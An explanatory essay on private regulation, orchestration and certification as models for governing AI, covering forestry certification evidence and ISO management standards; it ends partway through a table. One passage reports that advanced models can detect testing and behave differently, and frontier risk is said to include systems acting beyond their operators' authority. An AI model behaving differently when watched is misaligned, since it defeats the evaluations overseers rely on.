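# Private Regulation and Orchestration as Models for Governing AI

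## What private regulation and orchestration are

Private regulation is the writing, monitoring or enforcement of rules for business conduct by bodies other than states: industry associations, campaign groups, standards organisations, audit firms, and companies that set conditions for their own suppliers or customers. It is transnational when the rules apply across borders. *Transnational Private Regulation* (Verbruggen and Paiement, 2017) names the medieval *lex mercatoria*, the customary law of merchants, as arguably the first example, and describes the practice's recent spread into finance, food safety, labour conditions and the environment. Governments often back private regulation. When a government enlists and supports private bodies that it cannot command, political scientists call this orchestration. Both practices matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because much of what restrains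 AI companies is their own policies, their suppliers' contract terms and standards that no law requires them to follow.

The usual explanation for the growth of private regulation is that businesses expanded beyond the reach of national regulators. The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal cite a count of 77,000 transnational firms with about 770,000 subsidiaries. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) explain that treaties are poorly suited to regulating companies on that scale because they need ratification and usually reach companies only through national law. The sociologist Tim Bartley thinks this explanation is too simple. He argues that a need for rules does not explain why so many schemes took the form of certification, which in the cases he studied came out of political fights over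 regulation and the compromises that followed.

### Voluntary rules and the work of regulating

Private rules are voluntary only in the sense that no law requires a company to follow them. Abbott and Snidal point out that campaigners, customers and trade associations can make them mandatory in practice. For example, a supplier has little choice but to follow a code if its largest buyer insists on it.

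Some private standards need hardly any policing. A maker of electrical plugs gains from using the same shape as other makers, and gains more as more of them adopt it. A limit on pollution does need policing, because each company does best if its rivals pay for clean production and it does not. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all complied, but each has a reason to cheat. Abbott and Snidal study voluntary rules for problems of this second kind. Much of AI safety resembles pollution in this respect, since a developer that delays a profitable model for more testing bears the whole cost of the delay while its competitors keep selling theirs.

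Regulation also involves several tasks, which different bodies can perform: putting a problem on the agenda, writing the rule, carrying it out inside the company, monitoring compliance, and enforcement, which includes deciding whether a breach has occurred and punishing it. In the clothing industry, for example, campaign groups put factory working conditions on the agenda by attacking brands such as Nike. Social Accountability International, a non-profit organisation, issued a standard for suppliers' labour practices in 1997. Factory managers carry out such a standard, independent auditors check compliance, and brands may punish a breach by no longer ordering from the factory. A scheme like this can be strong at one stage and weak at another. A strict standard does little if the auditor ignores breaches or no buyer cares about the result.

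### The governance triangle

*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) maps such schemes as points on a triangle, with states at the top corner and firms and civil society at the lower two. The larger a group's share in running a scheme, the closer the scheme lies to that group's corner.

The Blue Angel, an environmental label that Germany launched in 1978, is close to the states' corner even though it is voluntary, because a scheme's position depends on who governs it and not on how binding it is. Responsible Care, a programme that the chemical industry set up in 1987 after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, is near the firms' corner. The Sullivan Principles of 1977, a code for companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid, are near the civil-society corner. Schemes governed by more than one group are further in. The Forest Stewardship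 Council, which certifies forests, is between firms and campaign groups. The Kimberley Process of 2003, which targets the trade in diamonds that funds wars, is in the middle because all three groups take part.

The dates of the schemes on the map give a rough history. Abbott and Snidal find that before 1985, states and intergovernmental organisations did almost all the regulation of labour, the environment and human rights. Codes written by single companies and by campaign groups multiplied from the mid-1980s, and joint schemes followed. Few schemes on the map involve only states and firms, and even fewer involve only states and civil society.

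A single point on the triangle can't show when one group dominates the writing of a standard but has no part in checking compliance. The civil-society corner also combines trade unions, student groups and ethical investors. Gorwa (2019), in *The platform governance triangle*, warns that only the relative position of the points means much, but he still found the triangle useful when applied to technology companies. He places Germany's 2017 law on illegal content in social networks with the states, Facebook's oversight body for content decisions with the firms, and the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation, which civil society groups and researchers wrote in 2018, with civil society.

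### Orchestration, delegation and command

The triangle shows who runs a scheme, but not how a government can get what it wants from a scheme it does not run. Abbott and Snidal took up that problem with Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl. Their chapter *Orchestration* (2015) sorts a government's options by whether it deals with companies directly or through an intermediary, and whether it can compel whoever it deals with.

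| | The government can compel | The government can only persuade and support |
|---|---|---|
| It deals with companies directly | Command | Collaboration |
| It works through an intermediary | Delegation | Orchestration |

Germany's social network law is an example of command because it makes platforms with more than two million users in the country liable if they do not remove illegal content quickly. The European Union's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, a non-binding arrangement between public authorities and platforms, is closer to collaboration. A city that hires a private company to run its waterworks is delegating. *Orchestrating Global Solution Networks* (2014) gives the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body that sets standards for companies' social and environmental reports, as an example of orchestration. The United Nations Environment Programme, which could not order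 companies to publish such reports, helped develop the initiative with CERES, an American non-profit.

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as a process in which an orchestrator enlists an intermediary, on a voluntary basis, to pursue a goal they share. The company whose conduct is to change is the target. The orchestrator first looks for a body that already wants roughly what it wants, then offers material support, such as money, or guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. It can attach conditions to this support to nudge the intermediary's priorities, but if the intermediary loses interest, it can do little except withdraw its help. Orchestration is therefore indirect, because the orchestrator works through the intermediary, and soft, because neither the intermediary nor the target has to obey.

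Under delegation, the government grants authority to an agent and can take it back, so it can choose the most capable agent and police its motives by contract. This policing often fails. For example, private water companies underinvested in maintenance, and many municipalities took the service back in the 1990s and 2000s. An orchestrator, by contrast, has to choose partners for their motives and accept whatever ability they have. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors backed multi-ethnic organisations that sincerely wanted reconciliation, but these had little influence because every side despised them for staying neutral. The same four scholars later generalised the problem into a trade-off between competence and control in *The governor's dilemma*.

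In practice, delegation and orchestration overlap. Governments hold formal power over their weapons contractors but rarely cancel a contract, because they have few other suppliers. Abbott and colleagues conclude that such a relationship is formally delegation but works as orchestration. A government that depended on two or three firms able to audit advanced AI would face the same difficulty, even if its contracts gave it formal power over them.

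Orchestration also works poorly when the intermediary stands to lose heavily. Abbott and colleagues give the example of Renaissance Italian cities, which hired military contractors called *condottieri* but could not make them fight battles that threatened their livelihood or their lives. An industry body would be in much the same position if a government asked it to block its largest member's main product.

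Governments and international organisations still use orchestration because it usually takes fewer resources than delegation and draws less attention from those who could veto a formal grant of power. The case studies in *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, the book that the four scholars edited, find that orchestration is pervasive and that states often welcome it because it lets them avoid creating strong institutions. It can decay into whitewashing, which gives the appearance of governance without the substance. Abbott and colleagues reply that where delegation is impossible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all. That is a low standard, and it doesn't settle who is accountable to the public. Voters can remove a government that supervises its agents badly, but they have no comparable power over a private standard-setter. Verbruggen and Paiement note that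 private standard-setters are also hard to hold to account through parliamentary committees, ombudsmen or judicial review.

### The shadow of the state

Companies often accept private rules because they fear public ones. The subtitle of Abbott and Snidal's 2009 chapter refers to this background threat as "the shadow of the state". Suppose a company thinks a new law has a one in two chance of passing and would cost $10 million to obey. A private code that would certainly prevent the law is then worth up to $5 million to the company. If the chance of a law falls to one in ten, the code is worth no more than $1 million. Private rules should therefore weaken when legislators lose interest, even if the danger has not changed.

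If a private code heads off legislation, a company that only pretends to follow it benefits as much as the rivals that bear the cost of complying. Abbott and Snidal mention companies that tried to avert mandatory rules with largely symbolic codes, some of which outsiders exposed as shams. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a well-known remedy, "responsive regulation", in which a public regulator begins with persuasion and moves up a pyramid of harsher measures if persuasion fails. Many countries lack a regulator that can do this, and the international system has no legislature that could turn a failed code into binding law. Abbott and Snidal consider these gaps a main reason why private regulation works less well across borders than within a well-run state.

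### From standard to certificate

Certification is the most familiar form of private regulation. A paint factory, for example, might want to show customers that it manages its environmental effects properly. The relevant standard is ISO 14001, written in 1996 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. The factory hires a certification body, whose auditors visit the site, read the records and interview staff. If they find that the factory meets the standard, the certification body issues a certificate. Customers may still doubt that the certification body is competent and willing to fail a client. To address this doubt, an accreditation body assesses the certification body's competence and impartiality. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this work.

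The factory pays the certification body, which in turn pays for its own accreditation. The certificate also covers less than a customer might suppose, because ISO 14001 is a management system standard. It prescribes how a factory sets goals, assigns duties and checks itself, but it doesn't limit the factory's emissions.

### The AI supply chain and frontier risk

An AI product reaches its user through a series of companies, each of which can set terms for the next. Nvidia and a few others design the specialised chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC make them. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses that power to train a general-purpose model, a system that learns from text and other data and can then write, reason and program. Application makers pay for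 access to the model and use it to build products such as legal research tools. Their software usually sends requests to the model through a connection called an application programming interface (API). The user deals with the application maker and may never learn whose model produced the answer. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and whoever has the files can run them without the developer's continuing permission.

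A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the frontier moves as models improve. Frontier risk is the danger of very large harm from such capabilities. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid, or a system might act in ways its operators did not authorise and cannot stop. Companies have reason to care about faults that harm their customers, who can complain, sue or change brands. But most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have dealt with the developer or its customers. Economists call such a loss an externality, and it is a problem for private regulation because neither party to the sale has much commercial reason to pay for preventing it.

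The ways to constrain AI companies differ in who writes the rules and who checks compliance, and they differ most in what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

| Lever | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A standards body, alone or with companies and campaign groups | A certification body that the company hires | Loss of the certificate, and of buyers who insist on it |
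| Accreditation | Bodies that write meta-standards, which are standards for certifiers, accreditors and standard-setters | An accreditation body | The certification body loses its accreditation |
| Licences, API terms and acceptable use policies | The model's developer | The developer, and application makers for their own customers | Loss of access to the model, or a lawsuit |
| Cloud and chip supply | The supplier, sometimes under a legal duty | The supplier | Loss of computing power |
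| Payments, app stores and hosting | The company that provides the service | The same company | Loss of income or of the route to users |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The industry body and its members | The body's staff or outside inspectors | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Orchestration | A private body, with a government's guidance | The private body or independent auditors | Loss of public support, and perhaps a law |
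| A developer's own safety commitments | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Bad publicity, and little more unless a law or contract backs the promise |

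## Getting companies to join: the record of forestry certification

A private scheme has no authority over companies that don't join, so it has to recruit companies before it can regulate them. Forestry is a good case to study because the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has recruited forest owners since 1993, and researchers have used satellite images to check what happened to the forests.

### From a failed treaty to a label

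Many northern governments hoped that the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro would produce a binding convention on forests. Northern and southern countries could not agree on the finance and technology for preserving forests, so the summit produced only a voluntary statement of principles. Environmental groups such as the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) then turned to the timber trade. After 18 months of consultation in ten countries, environmental groups, human rights organisations and companies founded the FSC.

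The FSC's standard has ten principles, which include obeying the law, respecting indigenous peoples' rights and protecting the areas most valuable for conservation. Its roughly 1,200 members vote in an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has the same weight however many members it has, so timber companies can't take over the FSC by signing up more timber companies. If the economic chamber had 500 members and the social chamber 200, a vote in the social chamber would count on average two and a half times as much as one in the economic chamber. Within each chamber, North and South each hold half the votes.

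Forest owners had little reason to want the label until buyers asked for it, so campaigners put pressure on retailers. In Britain, after protests and boycotts over tropical wood, the WWF organised companies into a buyers' group. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) describes a later campaign in Chile, where landowners were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. In September 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* that urged Americans to buy Chilean timber only if the FSC had certified it. The hardware chain Home Depot then helped arrange talks between campaigners and Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 both companies promised to stop clearing natural forest on their properties. Few American shoppers had heard of Arauco, but Home Depot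 had a reputation to protect and could buy its wood elsewhere.

Shoppers can't tell which forest a plank came from, so certification has to cover the supply chain as well as the forest. The forest owner holds a forest management certificate, which is valid for five years and depends on yearly inspections by an independent certification body. The sawmill, the furniture maker and the traders between them each hold a chain-of-custody certificate, which confirms that they keep track of the certified wood they handle. If one of them has no certificate, the companies further along can't sell the wood as certified. By 2012 there were about 24,000 chain-of-custody certificates in 107 countries. The FSC also lets companies mix certified wood with some kinds of uncertified wood, so some of the wood in a labelled product may not come from a certified forest.

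### The industry's own labels

Timber companies and landowners soon set up their own labels. The American forest industry launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. European forest owners followed in 1999 with what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes instead of writing one standard for all. PEFC is now the largest system in the world, with about two-thirds of all certified forest. *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) documents how the FSC competed with such schemes in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, Britain and Sweden.

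Competition of this kind could lower standards, because a company that dislikes one label can choose another. Greenpeace and other critics of PEFC argue that its national schemes offer weak protection where the forest industry is politically strong. In Chile, however, competition seems to have strengthened the weaker standard. The forestry trade association and several quasi-governmental agencies developed a national label called CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. Early outside assessments found its protection of natural forest weak, but the final standard for plantations clearly limited the clearing of natural forest. Heilmayr and Lambin think the FSC's presence may have caused the improvement. Arauco and CMPC had initially backed CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC, but they eventually sought FSC certification too because campaigners kept attacking the industry label.

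### Why a company joins

Cashore, Auld and Newsom call schemes like the FSC non-state market-driven governance. Levin (2014) explains that such schemes do not draw on a state's sovereign authority and must build their own authority and legitimacy. Buyers enforce them by refusing uncertified wood or paying more for certified wood. According to Cashore, a company might accept a scheme's authority because doing so is profitable, because it thinks doing so is right, or because certification has become the normal way to do business. A company that joined only for profit has no reason to stay once buyers stop caring whether wood is certified.

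The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed a related theory in their work on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They treat a voluntary scheme as a club whose members take on burdens, mainly doing more than the law requires, in return for a shared reputation that outsiders can't use. Stricter rules make the reputation more valuable but also make membership more demanding, so fewer companies join. Because members share one reputation, a member that cheats benefits from the others' efforts, and the club needs some way to catch it.

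As a hypothetical example, two producers each sell 100,000 cubic metres of wood a year. One, an exporter, sells 60,000 of them to foreign retailers that require a certificate. The other, a local supplier, sells 5,000 to such retailers and the rest to domestic builders, who don't require one. A producer without a certificate has to sell the retailers' share to other buyers for $10 less per cubic metre. A strict scheme costs either producer $300,000 a year, mostly because the producer has to leave valuable trees standing, and a lenient scheme costs $40,000.

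| | Exporter | Local supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss without any certificate | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| Net gain from joining the strict scheme | $300,000 | −$250,000 |
| Net gain from the lenient scheme if all the retailers accept it | $560,000 | $10,000 |
| Net gain from the lenient scheme if half the retailers accept it | $260,000 | −$15,000 |

If only the strict scheme exists, the exporter joins and the local supplier stays out. If a lenient scheme appears and every retailer accepts it, both producers choose it and the strict scheme loses all its members. If half the retailers refuse the lenient label, the exporter is $40,000 better off under the strict scheme, and the local supplier joins neither. The strict scheme survives only because some buyers can tell the labels apart and care about the difference. ForestEthics encouraged buyers to make this distinction when it told Americans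 to accept only FSC timber.

Now suppose the local supplier has always left its valuable trees standing, so strict certification costs it only $30,000 in audit fees. It joins and gains $20,000 a year without changing anything in its forest.

### What happened to the forests

Certification is hard to evaluate if well-run forests are the most likely to join, because certified forests will then look better than uncertified ones even if the certificate has no effect. To address this, the studies of Chile and Mexico match certified properties with uncertified ones that are similar in features such as size, location and terrain. They also look at change over time, so that a lasting difference between two owners, such as one being more careful, does not count as an effect of the certificate.

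Heilmayr and Lambin compared land use on Chilean forestry companies' properties in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. In the earlier period, owners converted 2.35% of the natural forest on the average property to plantations each year. The study covered the FSC, CERTFOR and the no-clearing agreement that followed the Home Depot talks. Together, the three schemes cut the annual rate of conversion by between 2% and 23%. FSC certification alone cut it by 0.87 percentage points, give or take 0.37, and the no-clearing agreement alone cut it by 0.51 points. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect. Properties under several schemes did no better than properties under one, and sometimes did worse.

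These gains are small compared with what the schemes promised. All three prohibited conversion, yet together they saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners in the study converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years. Part of the gap arises because the later period includes some years before the schemes began. The combined effect was also not statistically significant in one of the alternative calculations. Still, the schemes reached land that was under pressure. Before they began, member properties were losing natural forest at more than twice the average rate for central Chile, whereas governments often put nature reserves in remote places that nobody was about to clear. The no-clearing agreement in particular covered companies that campaigners had identified as most in need of reform, while early FSC members had lower conversion rates to begin with.

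The results from Mexico are less encouraging. In the working paper *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2015), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter compared 64 forest units that held an FSC certificate at some point with 2,946 that never did. They used satellite images to measure how much of each unit its owners cleared every year from 2001 to 2012. Certification had no significant effect on clearing, whether they looked at all certified years, the first five-year certificate, or the two years before it, when an owner might have been preparing for the audit. They reached the same conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2018.

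One likely reason is that early promoters in Mexico concentrated on recruiting forests that were already well run. The average unit in the sample lost only 0.1 percent of its area a year, which left little clearing to prevent. In an earlier study of more than 1,000 corrections that auditors demanded from 35 Mexican units, Blackman and other colleagues found that most concerned minor procedural matters. Many owners also dropped out. Of the roughly 100 Mexican units certified since 1996, only 48 still held a certificate in 2015.

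The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Based on the rounded figures in the Mexican working paper, the margin of error includes a fall in clearing of about a quarter, which is close to the upper estimate for the three Chilean schemes combined. The Mexican data therefore do not show a benefit, but they do not rule out a modest one.

Results from other countries are mixed too. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that FSC certification reduced deforestation but left more small gaps in the forest. The FSC, which has an interest in the result, reports a study in which certification lowered the probability of deforestation on private land in two states of the Brazilian Amazon. Two master's theses that Blackman and colleagues cite found no reduction in Peru or Cameroon. *Effectiveness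 of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) reviewed only studies with strong designs from developing countries, and those on certification were too few and too varied to combine into an average.

Certification may do more for wildlife than for tree cover. FSC rules lead logging companies in tropical Africa to close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers, which makes poaching harder. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* reports that benefit in a study of such forests. But the evidence on biodiversity is still thin. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias et al., 2024) found only 57 studies worldwide from 2004 to 2022. More than half came from the Americas and Europe, and 41% dealt with vascular plants, the group that includes trees and flowering plants.

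Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025), in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, examined more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant link between forest loss and the area under FSC or PEFC certification. A scheme can work well on its members' land yet barely affect the national total, because most of the damage happens elsewhere.

### Why so little certified forest is in the tropics

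The FSC's founders worried most about tropical forests, but the FSC recruited mainly outside the tropics. By September 2012 it had certified about 165 million hectares in 80 countries. Blackman and colleagues put the area in developing countries at 28 million hectares in 2014, about a sixth of that total, and some of those countries are not tropical. Most of the rest was in Europe and North America.

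Much of the explanation is in the table of invented producers. A Swedish or Canadian company that exports to careful retailers resembles the exporter, while a tropical producer that sells at home resembles the local supplier. Certification also costs tropical producers more because they usually start further from the standard. In Mexico, communities own most of the forest, and many smaller communities lack the skills to manage it sustainably. Where government is weak, owners who pay for legal and careful logging also have to compete with illegal loggers who don't.

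Certification has even less influence over people who clear forest to raise cattle or grow soy. They do not need to sell the timber, so losing timber customers does not threaten them. Home Depot could pressure a Chilean plantation company as a timber buyer, but it had no such leverage over ranchers.

Governments sometimes give companies a reason to join. Mexico's environment ministry and its forest agency lacked the staff to enforce their own rules, so they offered owners economic and regulatory incentives to obtain FSC certificates, especially in the southern state of Oaxaca. This was orchestration because the ministry did not control the FSC. In the northern state of Durango, which had nearly half of the certified units in the study, owners wanted access to European markets.

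### Who would insist on a certificate for AI

For an AI developer, the picky buyers would be large organisations, such as banks, hospitals and insurers, that must answer to regulators and customers if an AI product leaks records or makes bad decisions. Many of them already ask software suppliers for proof of good security. Governments could also make certification a condition of public contracts, as many have done for timber. People who use a free chatbot at home are less likely to ask for certification, like the builders who never ask where their wood came from.

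Buyers have less leverage over AI developers than over timber companies, for two reasons. Home Depot could find other timber, but a company that has built its products around one of a few leading models can't easily switch. And a developer that lets anyone download its model for free may, much like the rancher, have no sales to picky buyers to lose. Even determined buyers would mostly ask for things that protect themselves, such as privacy and reliability, and not for the safety of outsiders.

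A certificate can also matter to a developer because of what governments might do. Graeme Auld, who co-wrote *Governing through markets*, later applied the experience of earlier private schemes to AI. Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) describe three pathways by which companies and campaigners use private standards in their dealings with states:

- **Oppose and fend off.** They set up private rules to keep the state out. CERTFOR comes close to this, because its backers wanted to demonstrate that the industry could regulate itself.
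- **Engage and push.** They develop private rules in order to persuade governments to adopt particular ones.
- **Lead and inspire.** They try out rules that no government has considered feasible, and so provide a blueprint for later reform. The FSC fits best here, since its founders wrote rules that states had failed to agree on, and many governments later referred to certified wood in their purchasing policies.

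In 2022 Auld and colleagues judged that "engage and push" prevailed in AI ethics standards, and that early standards might gain a lasting advantage. The Responsible AI Institute, where two of the four authors worked, lists several examples in its summary of the article. They include the institute's own certification programme, which it developed with experts convened alongside the World Economic Forum, and the Toronto Declaration, in which Amnesty International and Access Now called on governments and companies to deal with the risks of AI. These examples show organisations trying to influence governments, but they don't show that developers will accept a costly rule.

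The article also gives reasons why this pattern might not last. Demands for regulation could grow until companies turn to private rules to fend off costly laws. A conspicuous AI failure could change what people expect the rules to cover. Governments and professions could also write standards for their own circumstances, which would increase the number of labels. *Design-by-Analogy* (Faveri and Auld, 2024) counted several certification programmes under way or planned, including the institute's own, Denmark's D-seal, and government schemes in Ireland and Malta. More labels would make it harder for buyers to tell strict ones from lenient ones, and the strict label in forestry depended on buyers being able to do so.

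The institute reports that many organisations it works with prefer rules for their own industry to general ones. This is reasonable from their point of view, since a hospital and a bank worry about different failures. But if a hospital asks for a certificate for its diagnostic software, and a bank for its credit-scoring tool, nobody may be responsible for requesting one for the general-purpose model that both tools are built on.

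## Writing the standard: ISO management standards and their AI version

A standard for a general-purpose AI model could require a result, a technique or a way of managing the work. For a paint factory, for example, a result standard might limit how much solvent escapes per litre of paint, and a technique standard might require a particular filter on the chimney. A management standard such as ISO 14001 covers only how the factory manages its environmental effects, and lets it choose its own targets and techniques.

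A result standard lets companies look for the cheapest solution, but it only works if someone can measure the result. In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Mueller and Yoo doubt that this is possible for much of AI. Regulators can set a numerical limit on a pollutant, but AI risks are varied and can rarely be expressed as one number. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that tests are also becoming less reliable, because advanced models can increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently. It is easier to check whether a company uses a required technique, but the rule may remain in force after the technique stops being useful. A management standard avoids these difficulties and suits almost any organisation, but it lets the company decide how much harm is acceptable.

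### How ISO writes a standard

ISO develops AI standards with a sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country takes part through one national standards body, and Mueller and Yoo count 165 member countries. A company that wants to change a draft has to work through its national body, which chooses which experts to send and what position to take.

The countries in the relevant committee first vote on a proposal for the standard. Experts then write a working draft, the committee comments on it, and a revised draft goes to all the national bodies for a twelve-week vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the voting countries that are active in the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If the draft needs technical changes, a final eight-week vote follows. The process usually takes about three years.

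ISO also aims for consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. Mueller and Yoo imagine a standards body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a draft. If nearly everyone else supports the draft and has made a genuine effort to meet the objections, the body can still declare consensus. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, which would protect minorities much as the FSC's equally weighted chambers do.

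Large companies employ specialists who work only on standards and can respond to every proposal. Few campaign groups can afford this. But in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that influence in ISO and the IEC also depends on how a country organises its standards-setting. They concluded from surveys of companies that European companies did better than American ones. A typical European country had a single national body that told companies about new proposals early and then presented one position. American companies worked through many competing standards organisations and often heard about a draft too late to change it.

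### Are committees the right authors?

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as a second-best solution. No regulator is expert, quick and democratically accountable all at once, so they compare private standards with actual legislatures and agencies. They argue that companies know the technology better than officials do, and that agencies struggle to hire experts when a new PhD in AI can earn up to $800,000 a year. Private standards can also apply across borders without a treaty, and companies can abandon a bad one without waiting for a legislature to repeal it.

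The obvious objection is that industry will write rules that suit itself. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies dominate public rule-making too, citing a study in which industry groups had 170 times more informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) than public-interest groups had. They add that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers have competing interests, so no single group can easily control a committee. This second reply is weak where the people harmed would be outside the industry, because companies that disagree about which of them should pay for a safety measure may all prefer to go without it.

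Mueller and Yoo also think private bodies can move faster than legislatures. European lawmakers, for example, spent more than a year on a draft law that assumed each AI system had a single use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT's release. ISO's record is less impressive. The joint ISO and IEC committee has worked on AI since 2017 but did not publish its management standard until December 2023, while the European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and passed it by June 2024. Revisions can also be slow. ISO is supposed to update each standard about every five years, but Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, notes that the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 missed its expected update in 2022.

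Rushing a standard would also be risky. In the 1980s ISO designed an elaborate set of rules for computer networks before engineers had much experience of what worked. Many governments backed the rules, but they lost to simpler protocols that internet engineers had already tested. Mueller and Yoo cite this case to warn that a premature AI safety standard might give only an illusion of safety.

They also criticize ISO and the IEC. Independent experts and campaign groups have no formal way to take part directly, and reading the AI management standard costs 199 Swiss francs (about $250). Their argument therefore supports open standards bodies more strongly than it supports ISO and the IEC, which wrote the best-known AI standard.

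### What ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 have achieved

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, grew out of a series that ISO launched in the 1980s. It requires an organisation to find out what its customers need, pay attention to the law, control how it works, keep records, audit itself and correct the causes of defects. It contains no test of the product. An old criticism is that a company could therefore be certified for making a useless product as long as every unit matched the specification, though this is a little unfair given the requirements on customers' needs and the law.

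Both standards are widely used. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, covering 2.3 million sites, and 676,232 for ISO 14001, covering 1.2 million. ISO (2017) counted 1,106,356 and 346,189 certificates, respectively, for 2016. The trend between those years is unclear because GlobalSTD gives only 837,978 certificates for ISO 9001 in 2023, and Kline warns that the 2023 counts are not comparable with earlier ones.

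ISO 9001 certification seems to be associated with business success. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted the standard with matched companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster and paid more. The evidence that their workers suffered fewer injuries was much weaker. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certification. Even if the standard caused all of these gains, most of them went to the companies and their employees.

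ISO 14001 is a closer precedent for AI safety because pollution harms outsiders. A facility that adopts it first reviews its environmental practices and must have a plan to correct problems. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) estimates that setting up the management system and having it audited cost $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Facilities with a troubled record might be more likely to seek certification, so they first estimated each facility's likelihood of certifying from its earlier violations, inspections, emissions and size, and then estimated the effect of certification. Certification reduced the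 time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year, with a margin of error from roughly one point to 14.

Without adjustment, the gap was only four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance about 11.4% of the time and the others about 12.5%. Most of the 25 days therefore depends on the model's estimate of how badly the certified facilities would have done without certification. Even the unadjusted averages are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, and 96% of the sample had no certificate. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski report that members on average also pollute less.

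If the effect is real, one explanation is that many violations come from ignorance. A manager who has to list the plant's legal duties may discover one that nobody was meeting, and an outside audit makes it harder to ignore. But a facility can keep its ISO 14001 certificate without improving its compliance, and Potoski and Prakash recognised that some might join without following the rules. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared certified facilities and found better environmental performance at those that carried out ISO 14001 more thoroughly. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell a thorough facility from one that updates its manual just before an audit.

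### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A hypothetical developer that sells access to a language model shows how it works.

**Context and leadership.** The developer chooses which of its activities the management system will cover, in this case the development and sale of its models, and identifies the people with an interest in those activities. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

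For its risk assessment, the developer has to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and accepts any risk that scores 12 or less. For the risk that someone uses the model to make a biological weapon, it enters a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2, which gives a score of 10, so it accepts the risk.

**Impact assessment.** The developer also has to consider the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including the consequences of foreseeable misuse. This covers outsiders, whom ISO 9001 largely leaves out. The developer records that an engineered epidemic could kill many people and factors this into its severity score.

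**Controls.** An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing, event logs, suppliers and incident reports. The developer chooses the ones it needs and must justify leaving any out. It sets its own testing rule, which allows it to release a model that refuses at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. Its testers send 1,000 such requests. The model refuses 960 and gives usable help with the other 40, so it passes, and a senior manager formally accepts the remaining risk.

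**Support and operation.** The developer has to employ competent staff, keep documents, carry out its plans and repeat its assessments when something important changes.

**Internal audit and management review.** Someone who did not do the work checks whether the developer followed the standard and its own rules. Senior managers then review the result.

**Improvement.** When the developer breaks a requirement, it must correct the problem and look for the cause. But if a user obtains usable weapons advice after the release, the developer can argue that it broke no requirement, because its testing rule allowed some failures.

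An auditor from a certification body then examines the same records and has little reason to refuse the certificate. If 10,000 similar requests reached the model in a month, it would give usable help about 400 times. An auditor who knew some biology might challenge the likelihood score, because the standard asks for risk assessments that produce valid results. Nothing else in the standard comes as close to stopping the release, and it depends on the auditor's expertise. (In 2025 ISO (2025) published additional requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.)

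The standard would be more useful against a careless developer, as these variations on the example show.

| What the developer does | Relevant requirement | Should the audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
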